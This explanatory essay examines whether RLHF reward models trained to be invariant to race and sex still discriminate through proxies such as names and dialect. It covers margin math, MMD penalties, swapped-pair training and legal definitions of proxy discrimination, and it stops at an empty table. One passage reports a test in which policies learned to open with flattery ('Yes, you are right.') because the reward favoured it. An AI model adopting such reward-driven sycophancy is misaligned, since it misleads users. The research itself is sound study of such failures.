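# Do Reward Models Made Invariant to Protected Attributes Still Discriminate Through Proxies?

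## How a reward model can treat groups differently

A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on comparisons in which people (or another AI system) pick the better of two responses. They then use its scores to train the language model, known technically as the policy, to make high-scoring responses more likely. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard step in turning a model that has only learned to predict text into a chatbot.

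A reward model's scores can depend on things that should not matter, such as a person's race or sex, and training then passes this dependence on to the policy. Some researchers propose to fix this by training the reward model so that its score stays the same whatever the person's race or sex. How well this works depends on how group membership affects the score.

Suppose a bank's AI assistant reads letters from loan applicants and answers "approve" or "decline". During training, a reward model scores both answers. Each letter gives the applicant's income and debts, nearly always includes a name, and may state the applicant's race or sex. Race and sex are protected attributes, characteristics on which the law forbids certain kinds of discrimination. For US lending, American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* also lists color, age and national origin. The name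 is a proxy, which means it isn't legally protected itself but carries information about an attribute that is. A dialect or postcode can also be a proxy.

### From comparisons to scores

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt $x$, the response $y_w$ that the rater preferred and the response $y_l$ that the rater rejected. To get scores out of such records, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

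$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The difference inside the last bracket, the score of one response minus the score of another response to the same prompt, is the reward margin. A margin of zero predicts an even split among raters. A margin of 2 predicts that about 88% of them will choose the response with the higher score.

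Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, and the correction is strongest when the model scores the rejected response higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the scores as absolute measurements. The loss does not force scores for answers to one applicant's letter onto the same scale as scores for answers to another's.

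The records also omit the raters' reasons. If raters mostly approved applicants who wrote polished English, the data show that they preferred "approve" but not whether they based that choice on income or on the English. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes spurious correlations to this missing information, in place of which the model learns whatever patterns recur across the dataset.

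Once the reward model exists, developers train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, the policy as it stood before this stage. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved away from it, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution:

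$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

### Why only margins matter

Suppose the reward model adds a constant $c$ to every answer to one letter because the letter mentions that the applicant is a man. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of the other. It also cancels in the solution for the policy, because the numerator and $Z(x)$ both grow by the factor $e^{c/\beta}$. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

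For the loan letter, dividing the probability of "approve" by the probability of "decline" makes the point visible:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{approve} \mid x)}{\pi^*(\text{decline} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{approve} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{decline} \mid x)} \cdot e^{m(x)/\beta}, \qquad m(x) = r(x,\text{approve}) - r(x,\text{decline}).$$

If two letters are identical except that one comes from a man and the other from a woman, the reward treats the applicants differently only if the margin $m$ differs between the letters. A reward model could score both answers much lower on the woman's letter without harming her, as long as it lowered both scores by the same amount. But if the reference model already favours the man, equal margins multiply both applicants' odds by the same factor and leave the ratio between them unchanged.

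In practice, training doesn't reach the exact solution, but a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the same property. It samples several responses to one prompt and standardises their scores against one another, so adding the same constant to all of those scores doesn't change the update.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, measured how much of a real reward model's sensitivity is of this harmless kind. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in naming a black or a white person, or a woman or a man, and scored the same response under both. Responses scored about 0.24 higher on average under the white prompt than the black one, and under the male prompt than the female one. GRPO ignores this average gap because it is a constant. But the racial gap was 0.33 for responses that the policy had produced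 for the white prompt and only 0.15 for those it had produced for the black prompt. Half the difference, about 0.09, is a bonus that a response gets under the prompt it was produced for; for gender the bonus is about 0.15. This bonus, which an audit of the average gap alone would miss, does alter margins, so it rewards the policy for answering the two groups differently.

Constants matter again when someone compares raw scores across prompts, for instance by keeping only training examples that score above a fixed threshold.

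### Four places where a group can enter

A reward model can most obviously treat people differently when the prompt describes them, as it does the applicant here, who may not get the loan as a result. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 70 yes-or-no questions, several of them about loans, in which "yes" is always the good outcome for the person described. Filling the question templates with nine ages, three genders and five races produced 9,450 prompts, and a second version used names to hint at race and gender. The language model tested, Claude 2.0, which is long out of date, favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60. The race and gender effects were weaker when only a name hinted at them. The same design can be used for reward models by comparing margins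 instead of probabilities of "yes".

The applicant might also use the assistant herself, to polish her letter before she sends it. Nobody is deciding on her loan yet, but her group can still affect the assistant's answers, through a name in its memory or the way she writes. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) distinguish fairness towards the user from "third-person" fairness towards people whom a system ranks or judges. They looked for worse answers and for stereotyped ones, such as steering Mary towards nursing and John towards medicine. Across real ChatGPT prompts, they found no significant difference in quality between male and female names. A language model acting as grader flagged harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of response pairs overall, but in more than 2% when an older model wrote stories. A single user would not notice a difference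 of that size, because it appears only across many responses.

Two responses to the same letter share a prompt, so the effect of a cue in the prompt may cancel when their scores are compared, but a penalty on the wording of one response directly changes the margin between them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared 17 reward models on texts in White Mainstream English and on machine translations of those texts into African American Language. The models' choices matched the recorded preferences about four percentage points less often on the translations, and the scores favoured replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language. Mire and colleagues argue that this harms speakers of the dialect both because the system works less well for them and because it treats their language as deficient. For the bank's customer, the dialect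 of the reply affects how the assistant talks to her more than whether it approves her.

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, isolated a cue in the response by adding "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of otherwise identical responses. They found that the prefixes shifted the reward models' choices. They offer the prefixes as a diagnostic, since hardly any real response starts that way.

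Finally, differences in treatment can come from the raters, who leave no mark on the text. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard practice, in which developers pool everyone's judgments and fit one reward model to the pool. If groups of raters want different things, that model will favor some preferences over others. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts. People who rated the same response disagreed in about 85% of cases, and part of the disagreement followed group lines. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. Models tuned on different groups' ratings differed in behavior by roughly 3 to 5 percentage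 points. How the team combined the ratings mattered more, with keeping all of them cutting toxicity by about 53% more than taking a majority vote. Ali and colleagues tuned their models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, so applying their result to reward models requires a small inference.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score every answer option in questions from US opinion surveys, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The ranking of groups by how closely their answers matched the scores was fairly similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. People from the American South with less formal education matched best. Among ethnic groups alone, the correlation was only 0.3. The method cannot separate the raters' influence from that of the text used to train the underlying language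 models.

In the loan case, if raters hold cash wages or a crowded household against an applicant, a reward model trained on their ratings will do the same. The letter doesn't have to mention the applicant's race, and a score that ignores race completely would still reflect the raters' judgment.

### Invariance and the two legal terms

The simplest test for bias is an attribute swap, which replaces the words that name a group and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Demir and colleagues do this with fixed rules that exchange "she" and "he" or "black" and "white" but leave phrases such as "Black Friday" alone. They acknowledge that the rules do not change names or implicit cues. In the loan letter, a swap changes "a Black woman who runs a bakery" to "a white woman who runs a bakery" but keeps the signature, the street and the phrasing.

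Counterfactual invariance demands more. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, write $Z$ for the attribute and $T(z)$ for the prompt and response that would have existed had $Z$ taken the value $z$. The reward model is invariant if

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

$T(z)$ covers everything in the text that the attribute causes. Had the applicant been a man, the letter might have carried a different name, a different work history and perhaps a higher salary, and an invariant model would have to give both letters the same score. A reward model can therefore pass every attribute swap and still fail this definition. Demir and colleagues use the same term more loosely, for prompts that differ only in the stated demographic words. Nobody can observe the letter that the applicant would have written as a man, so Wang and colleagues train for a weaker condition,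 statistical independence between the score and the attribute. Under their causal assumptions, every invariant model meets that condition, but a model can meet it without being invariant. The definition is stricter than training requires in one respect, because equal margins would be enough.

US law instead distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, as when a bank declines an applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens one group more without sufficient justification, and a rule against lending in certain postcodes could qualify. The use of disparate impact in consumer lending is disputed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from its rules with effect from 21 July 2026, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*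 (Cooley, 2026). Two organisations have sued over the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

The question is whether a reward model that is invariant to protected attributes still discriminates through proxies, and whether invariance is what the ban on disparate treatment requires. There are four views of what makes a reward model fair. Under the first, the score only has to avoid using the protected attribute. Under the second, it must avoid using proxies as well. Under the third, fairness depends on how results compare across groups, whatever the inputs. Under the fourth, the score may use a feature if it is relevant to the task, so a loan decision could take account of income but not surname.

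## The case for making rewards blind to protected attributes

People who hold the first view think that if two letters to the bank differ only in the applicant's race or sex, a reward model must give both the same margin between its rewards for "approve" and "decline". They base this on an old principle of justice, that like cases deserve like treatment. Income and debts affect whether an applicant will repay. If two applicants match on these and one has a lower margin because she is a woman, the reward model has treated her worse for a reason unrelated to lending.

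The rule is also easy to check. An auditor needs only the reward model and two versions of a letter. She scores both answers under each version, and if the margin between them changes, that counts against the model, whatever happens to other applicants. Kumar and colleagues used such checks to measure bias, counting how often a reward model picked each of two copies of a response that differed only in a prefix such as "I am a woman." A model unaffected by the prefix would pick each copy half the time, so the distance from 50% measures the bias. Comparing results across groups, by contrast, requires many applicants, a record of each one's race, and a decision about which of them are comparable.

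That decision is hard because people disagree about what groups are owed. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups. Equalized odds requires equal approval rates across groups among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would not. If the share who would repay differs between groups, no model that can tell good risks from bad ones satisfies both. A bank that only requires its model to ignore protected attributes does not have to choose between them.

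### The principle and its defenders

Blindness also means that the bank doesn't adjust anyone's score by race or sex, which matters most to people who defend blindness on principle. The lawyer Stewart Baker makes this case in *Stealth Quotas*, a 2022 essay on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He imagines a university that trains a model on old applications and the grades those students later earned. If developers then penalise the model until it recommends a different racial mix, some applicants lose a place because of their race. Baker thinks no retraining can be fair to both individuals and groups, and that Americans prefer fairness to individuals when they have to choose. He also worries that developers make the adjustment long before a model reaches its users, who see only the balanced results. This worry applies well to reward models, since a bank would use the finished assistant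 and might never see the reward scores that trained it.

In a Manhattan Institute report, VerBruggen (2025) describes colorblindness as the backbone of US antidiscrimination law. He wants the law to protect white and Asian people, as well as black people and other minorities, from discrimination.

The US government has taken a similar position in court. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The department objected that the law required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. In its complaint, the government warned that the law "coerces deployers to engage in demographic-conscious use of AI", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *xAI v. Weiser*. The court paused the case before ruling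 on these arguments. Colorado replaced the law in May, and the new one drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

These arguments concern algorithms and law in general. Applying them to a reward model requires a further argument, because a reward model grades possible answers and does not itself make decisions about applicants. But if its margins differ by race, the decisions of an assistant trained on them will too, and the principle applies to those decisions.

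### Invariance as an engineering fix

Most people who build invariant reward models have a different motive, which is to prevent errors caused by spurious correlations. These are patterns in the preference data that don't reflect what makes a response good. Wang and colleagues treat discrimination as one of four such errors. The others are a bias towards long answers, a bias towards flattery, and reliance on irrelevant concepts, as when a model rates any restaurant review that mentions food as positive. Wang and colleagues argue that collecting more data doesn't fix these errors because the new data contain the same patterns.

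Demir and colleagues likewise want a model's outputs to be "blind to non-causal input features". They trace the idea to Kusner and colleagues, who in 2017 called a prediction fair if it would stay the same had the person belonged to another group. Garg and colleagues applied this to text in 2019 by swapping words that name a group. Veitch and colleagues extended it in 2021 to any attribute that should not affect a prediction.

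The two motives lead to the same rule for the loan letter, but they can lead to different rules when a protected attribute is relevant to the task. An engineer trains the model to ignore sex because it is irrelevant to which answer is better. That reason disappears where sex is relevant, as it can be in medicine, and Demir and colleagues let their models use demographic information when the task calls for it. Someone who holds blindness as a principle would still forbid a lender to use sex, even if it predicted repayment. The engineer's motive also rests on a judgment that can't be derived from the data. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that the "true" causes in their method are whatever the user believes them to be.

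Some developers want to comply with the law. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, reports that programmers tend to leave race out of a model's inputs because US antidiscrimination law leans towards colorblindness. If the input is a table of applicants, they can do this by deleting a column. But a reward model reads free text, where race and sex can turn up anywhere, so developers have to train it to ignore them.

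### How the causal reward model works

Wang and colleagues start from counterfactual invariance. They write $T^{Z,\perp}$ for the part of the text that the attribute $Z$ does not influence. A score is invariant exactly when it depends only on this part. In the loan letter, this part would include the current interest rate but not the applicant's title or first name.

The direct way to train such a score is to show the model real texts alongside their counterfactual versions, but those versions are hard to produce. Wang and colleagues use length as an example. Given a response of length 100, it is very hard to produce the response that would have existed at length 50, because a shorter text has to leave something out. It is just as hard to produce the letter a woman would have written if she were a man.

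Instead, they look for a trace that invariance would leave in ordinary data. They draw a causal diagram in which the rater's choice depends on the true reward, with an extra arrow running straight from the attribute to the choice to represent biased raters. Under the assumptions of the diagram, the part of the text that $Z$ does not influence is statistically independent of $Z$. A score $f(T)$ that uses only that part must then be independent as well:

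$$f(T) \perp Z.$$

For the bank, this means scores on women's letters follow the same distribution as scores on men's. Training for this condition rules out many, but not all, models that aren't invariant.

The next step is to turn the condition into a number that training can reduce. Wang and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

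$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim P}[g(a)] - \mathbb{E}_{b \sim Q}[g(b)]\big)^2.$$

Each function $g$ in the class $\mathcal{F}$ computes a feature of a score, and the formula takes the feature whose average differs most between the two groups. A kernel, a rule for how similar two scores are, defines the class and makes the MMD practical to calculate. The MMD equals the average similarity within $P$, plus the average similarity within $Q$, minus twice the average similarity between them. With the common Gaussian kernel, it is zero only when the distributions are identical, so it detects differences that a comparison of averages would miss. If women's letters score 0 and 2 while men's letters both score 1, the averages are equal, but the MMD is about 0.35 for a kernel of width 1.

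An attribute with two values needs only one comparison. For an attribute with many values, Wang and colleagues sort the texts into $M$ bins and add up the MMD over all pairs of bins. For discrimination, they used the 35,567 examples containing demographic keywords from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public human preference dataset. They crossed four age groups with three genders and five races to get 60 bins, which form 1,770 pairs. Each bin would have about 530 training examples if the examples were spread evenly.

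The keywords are crude. "Old" and "senior" mark a text as elderly, "gay" and "queer" mark it as non-binary, and "middle eastern" counts as white. A keyword can appear in a text without describing the person the text is about, so a conversation about an old car could be marked as elderly. The lists contain no first names, so an applicant's letter signed "Maria" would go unmarked if she never stated her sex. Words for nationality and religion helped select the data but have no bins of their own.

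Training then minimises the full objective:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big] \;+\; \lambda \sum_{m,m' \in [M]} \mathrm{MMD}\big(p_m(r(x,y)),\, p_{m'}(r(x,y))\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary preference loss, which trains the scores to match the raters' choices. The second term is the independence penalty, where $p_m$ is the distribution of scores among the texts in bin $m$. The penalty grows whenever two groups' score distributions differ. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours similar distributions over agreement with the raters, and $\lambda = 0$ gives an ordinary reward model. Wang and colleagues also describe applying the penalty to the model's internal representation, the list of numbers from which it computes the score. That version is stricter, because identically distributed representations guarantee identically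 distributed scores, but the reverse need not hold.

The preference loss depends only on the margin between two answers to the same prompt, while the penalty compares raw scores from different prompts. A reward model can therefore reduce the penalty by adding a constant to the scores of both answers on every woman's letter, with no effect on the policy.

The objective above is the unconditional version, which pools preferred and rejected responses. The conditional version applies the penalty to each set separately. For example, suppose raters prefer "approve" on every letter. For each man, the model scores "approve" at 2 and "decline" at 0. For half of the women it scores both answers at 2, and for the other half it scores both at 0. Each group's pooled scores are half twos and half zeros, so the unconditional penalty is zero, even though the margin between the two answers is 2 for every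 man and 0 for every woman. The conditional penalty is positive because the preferred answer scores 2 for every man but for only half of the women. The preference loss would also penalize such an extreme result.

In practice, neither version is always better. In a test of flattery, Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred response 80% of the time and the rejected response 20% of the time. A policy trained with an ordinary reward model then used the phrase in all 50 of its sampled responses on 93% of test prompts. The conditional version cut this to 20%, while the unconditional version cut it only to 63%. This is probably because more of the responses with the phrase were correct, so even a model that scored only correctness would give them higher scores on average. The unconditional version penalizes that difference. The problem is smaller when only the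 prompt names the group, because each prompt then supplies one preferred and one rejected response. On film reviews, the conditional version made accuracy lower than that of an ordinary reward model, while the unconditional version made it higher. Both versions lowered the average discrimination score.

The penalty fits poorly with the principle of blindness. The unconditional version in effect applies demographic parity to scores instead of outcomes. The conditional version is closer to equalized odds, with the raters' choice in place of the true label. Baker objects to penalising a model when its results "lack the 'right' demographics", and a penalty on differences between groups' score distributions comes close to doing that. Developers can answer that they use group labels only during training, and that the finished model scores a letter without being told the applicant's race. It is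 debatable whether this counts as treating people by race. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, another law review article, disputes the assumption that every algorithm that takes race into account needs special justification.

### Other ways to train for invariance

Training on swapped pairs fits the principle better because it compares individual texts rather than the distributions of groups. Garg and colleagues penalised any difference between the toxicity scores of a comment and its swapped copy. Kumar and colleagues kept the ordinary preference loss and changed the data. They made three extra copies of each comparison, added randomly chosen prefixes to the two responses, and kept the rater's original choice as the label, so that the prefix doesn't help to predict which response is better. Keeping the label assumes that the prefix would not have changed the rater's choice. This training made the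 reward models much less likely to misjudge a response because of its prefix, with little loss of accuracy. Training on race prefixes also helped with gender prefixes, though less than training on gender prefixes did.

Other teams have a language model write the pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) labels some of the new pairs as ties to teach the model indifference. One method attaches two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie, so that the model learns not to reward features such as bullet points when the content is irrelevant. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a stronger method for faults such as jargon and vagueness. It takes pairs in which neither response has the fault, adds the fault to the rejected one, and teaches the model to prefer the originally chosen response. This method would be unsuitable for race or sex, because the model would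 learn to penalize any text that mentions the group.

Some methods reduce reliance on surface features without anyone having to name the features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a reward model that splits its internal representation into a causal and a non-causal part and computes the score from the causal part alone. A second predictor is trained to predict the raters' preferences from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail, which removes information about preferences from that part. The two parts together must still be able to reconstruct the original representation, so the model can't simply discard information. When the team added a flattering opener to the data, CausalRM's accuracy on familiar kinds of dialogue fell by 1.7 percentage points,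 compared with 11.4 for an ordinary reward model.

This design has a serious gap for protected attributes, because it counts information as "causal" if it helps predict what raters prefer. If raters favoured men, an applicant's sex would help predict the raters' choices, and training would favour keeping that information in the part of CausalRM that sets the score. Yang and colleagues tested length and flattery, where raters' choices are less likely to be the problem.

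Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, instead change how much each example counts. Rules rewrite the preferred response to neutralise its formatting, verbosity or tone, and the current reward model scores the result. The sensitivity $s_i$ of example $i$ grows with the change in margin and with the share of rewrites that reverse the preference. The example's weight in the preference loss is then

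$$w_i = \max(w_{\min},\, 1 - \gamma s_i),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction and $w_{\min}$, which the team put at 0.1, keeps every example in play. Timing turned out to matter. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.0 on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, after ordinary training and 73.1 when the team kept recomputing the weights, but only 66.4 when they fixed the weights before training began. To use the method on the loan letter, developers would have to rewrite the prompt, whereas Liu and colleagues rewrite only the preferred response. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) has a similar target, treating changes of length and tone as operations that should leave the score unchanged.

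| Method | What the score should ignore | Who labels it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence penalty (Wang and colleagues) | Age, gender and race, as mentioned in the text | Developers, through keyword lists |
| Swapped pairs (Kumar and colleagues) | Race or gender, as stated in a prefix | Developers, who write the prefixes |
| CausalRM (Yang and colleagues) | Anything that doesn't help predict raters' choices | Nobody; the preference data settle it |
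| Reweighting (Liu and colleagues) | Formatting, verbosity and tone | Developers, through rewriting rules |

### When the raters are biased

All of these methods learn what a good answer is from raters, who may be prejudiced. Kumar and colleagues found signs that the preference data are the main source of bias. The language models they used leaned in different directions on race and gender before training, but all leaned much the same way after training on the same kind of preference data (Reddit comments and their upvotes).

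Invariance handles one form of discrimination well. Suppose raters prefer "approve" on 90% of men's letters but on only 60% of women's letters that are otherwise identical. An ordinary reward model would learn margins of about 2.2 for the men and 0.4 for the women. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of letter can't reproduce this double standard, even though it is still in the data. If the two kinds are equally common, the model fits the data best by predicting 75% for everyone, a margin of about 1.1.

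Blindness fails when the prejudice works through another detail in the letter, such as cash wages or a crowded household. If raters distrust career breaks, which more women than men have taken, swapping the applicant's sex won't change the margin. Full counterfactual invariance might remove the effect, since the same applicant might have had no break as a man, but developers can't train for it directly. The conditional penalty has a further weakness here because it relies on the raters to judge which responses are good.

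Defenders of blindness can reply that the bank should correct its raters' judgments and leave the scores alone. VerBruggen calls for rigorous data analysis and audits to find and remove bias against black Americans and other minorities. Baker complains that policies against algorithmic bias don't distinguish between disparities caused by recent, intentional discrimination and those caused by history and individual choices. On this view, the bank would send its raters pairs of letters that differ only in the applicant's race or sex, drop the ratings of any rater who applies a double standard, and retrain the reward model. The bank would use race and sex in the audit but not to score applicants.

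The reply is strongest where decisions can be checked against outcomes. Baker's university can check its model against grades, and a lender can check its decisions against repayment. A reward model usually has no such outcomes to check against, so its accuracy is just its agreement with raters. That weakens Baker's complaint that correcting for bias makes a model less accurate, since a model that agrees less with prejudiced raters may be better. An audit with paired letters would expose a rater who marks down women, but it could not show whether a rater who marks down career breaks is prejudiced or prudent. Someone has to settle that by deciding which features a lender may use.

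## The case for barring proxies, and its basis in European law

Under the second view, a lender may not use a feature as a stand-in for a protected attribute. Suppose the bank's reward model gives "approve" a lower margin on letters signed "Maria" than on otherwise identical letters signed "Mark". An attribute swap does not change the signature, so the model can pass every swap and still treat women worse. People who hold this view think the bank is using the signature to do what the law forbids it to do directly.

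The classic example of proxy discrimination is redlining. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) describes how US banks and insurers, once the law barred them from using race openly, refused to serve mostly African American areas. Those firms chose the areas deliberately, but Prince and Schwarcz worry more about firms that discriminate unknowingly because a trained model finds the proxy by itself. They consider this "virtually inevitable" if the law forbids using a trait that carries information no permitted data can supply. Removing the obvious proxies only leads the model to less obvious ones. For example, an insurer's model without access to genetic tests or family history can use viewing habits, spending and location instead.

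The legal scholars Alexander and Cole hesitate to condemn unintended proxy use while it stays hidden. As Tschantz (2022) reports in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, they argue that the law bans even statistically accurate discrimination partly because its open use of race reinforces hostile attitudes, which a proxy that nobody has noticed can't do. Prince and Schwarcz reply, in effect, that some of these laws exist to prevent particular outcomes, and the proxy produces the same outcomes, such as Maria being denied the loan.

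### Capacity and use

Tschantz divides proxy discrimination into parts, the two most important being proxy capacity and proxy use. Proxy capacity is how accurately a feature can predict the protected attribute, and proxy use is how far a model's output depends on that feature. In a segregated city, a postcode has capacity for race even if no bank looks at it. A model uses the postcode only if changing it would change the output, and for a reward model the relevant output is the margin.

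*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) shows why the two need separate tests. If there are four postcodes of equal size, two entirely white and two entirely black, a bank that lends only in the white ones is using postcode as a proxy for race. A bank that lends in one white and one black postcode also uses postcode, but its rule is unrelated to race. Datta and colleagues therefore look for the proxy inside the calculation. They split the model into an intermediate step and everything that follows, and check whether the result of that step is both strongly associated with the attribute and able to change the decision.

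They measure the association between a step's result $X$ and an attribute $Z$ by

$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X,Z)}.$$

Here $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty remaining about $X$ once $Z$ is known, and $H(X,Z)$ is the total uncertainty about both. The measure runs from 0, when $X$ and $Z$ are unrelated, to 1, when each determines the other. In the example, the question "is this one of the two white postcodes?" scores 1, and the question that picks out one white and one black postcode scores 0. The full postcode scores 0.5, because it reveals race but race doesn't reveal which postcode someone lives in.

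For the second part, Datta and colleagues replace one random applicant's result at that step with another's and count how often the decision changes. A model has proxy use if some step passes a chosen threshold on both measures. They leave human experts to decide whether that use is wrong, since the law sometimes excuses it.

Looking inside the model also exposes a trick that comparing outcomes would miss. A bank that lends in white postcodes could add offers to people who have shown little interest in borrowing, until its offers no longer correlate with race. Its model would still use white postcodes to decide who gets what.

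Datta and colleagues require an association in both directions because someone with enough inputs can predict almost any protected attribute, so a one-way rule would ban most trained models. But the two-way rule can miss harm. Suppose half the bank's applicants are Black, a quarter of those write in African American Language, and nobody else does. Everyone who writes in the dialect is then Black, yet $d$ is only about 0.10, because most Black applicants don't write that way. A reward model that penalized the dialect would hurt only Black applicants and could still fall below the threshold.

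### Rival definitions of a proxy

A definition based on capacity and use together still covers cases that few people would call discrimination. Tschantz's example is a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, which is more common in some racial groups. A model that uses the test to predict sickle-cell disease uses a feature with capacity for race, but the test works for reasons that have little to do with race. Two other definitions are meant to address this problem, and both depend on how the feature, the attribute and the outcome are causally connected.

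In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) define a proxy as a variable that descends causally from the protected attribute and that people have chosen to label a proxy. Their examples include names and the language someone speaks at home. In their graph, arrows run from race to the proxy and from the proxy to the model's output. Race and the proxy can also each affect other features that feed into the output. The paper focuses on proxies because nobody can change an applicant's race to see what happens, but changing the name on a letter is easy.

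The model is free of proxy discrimination if, for any two values $p$ and $p'$ of the proxy,

$$\mathbb{P}(R \mid do(P=p)) = \mathbb{P}(R \mid do(P=p')).$$

$R$ is the output, and $do(P=p)$ means setting the proxy to $p$ by hand and letting everything it affects change with it. For example, if writing in a certain dialect lowers a letter's "clarity" rating by 2 points, a reward model that ignores dialect but adds 0.5 to the margin for every point of clarity will give such letters a margin 1 lower. To satisfy the equation, the model has to detect the dialect and add the 1 back. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that hiding the proxy is enough when it has no effect on the model's other inputs. Otherwise, barring a proxy can mean giving it to the model as an input, which a supporter of blindness would find hard to accept.

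The size of the correction is also hard to estimate. If race affects clarity by another route, such as unequal schooling, simply comparing letters with and without the dialect mixes that effect with the dialect's. The definition permits every influence of race that doesn't pass through a labelled proxy, so what it allows depends heavily on who labels the proxies.

Prince and Schwarcz ask instead why the feature is useful. In their graph, arrows run from the attribute to both the feature and the outcome, so the feature predicts the outcome only because it reveals the attribute. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants, so it is a proxy for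 genetic risk. Most of the people charged more are also African American, but Prince and Schwarcz would probably not call membership a proxy for race, since it would predict claims just as well in a model that included each customer's race.

They separate three versions of the graph:

- **Causal:** the attribute itself produces the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease does.
- **Opaque:** the attribute works through something that firms can't yet measure well. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, so without good data on care, a model that can't use sex will look for stand-ins for it.
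- **Indirect:** the attribute works through something measurable that the model doesn't have. If a job calls for height and the model lacks data on height, it might infer sex from Netflix viewing, and height from sex.

Better data can fix the last kind and may eventually fix the second. For example, insurers that record sudden braking have less need to consider a customer's sex.

The test for this definition is to add the attribute to the model and see whether the feature stops mattering. Tschantz warns that the result can depend on the algorithm. When two features predict equally well, a common method called ridge regression gives each a weight of 0.5, although either one alone would get a weight of 1, so each looks like a stand-in for the other.

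Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, whether a feature is a proxy in a reward model depends on why raters react to it, because the outcome the model predicts is the rater's choice. If raters mark women down, sex itself influences the outcome and a first name predicts it by revealing sex, which is a clear case of proxy discrimination. Dialect is a proxy if raters take it as a sign of race and react to the race, but not if they dislike the grammar itself, since dialect would then still predict their choices in a model that knew everyone's race. Prince and Schwarcz would count the second case as ordinary disparate impact, although the applicant's letter and lower margin are the same in both.

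| Feature | Datta and colleagues | Kilbertus and colleagues | Prince and Schwarcz |
|---|---|---|---|
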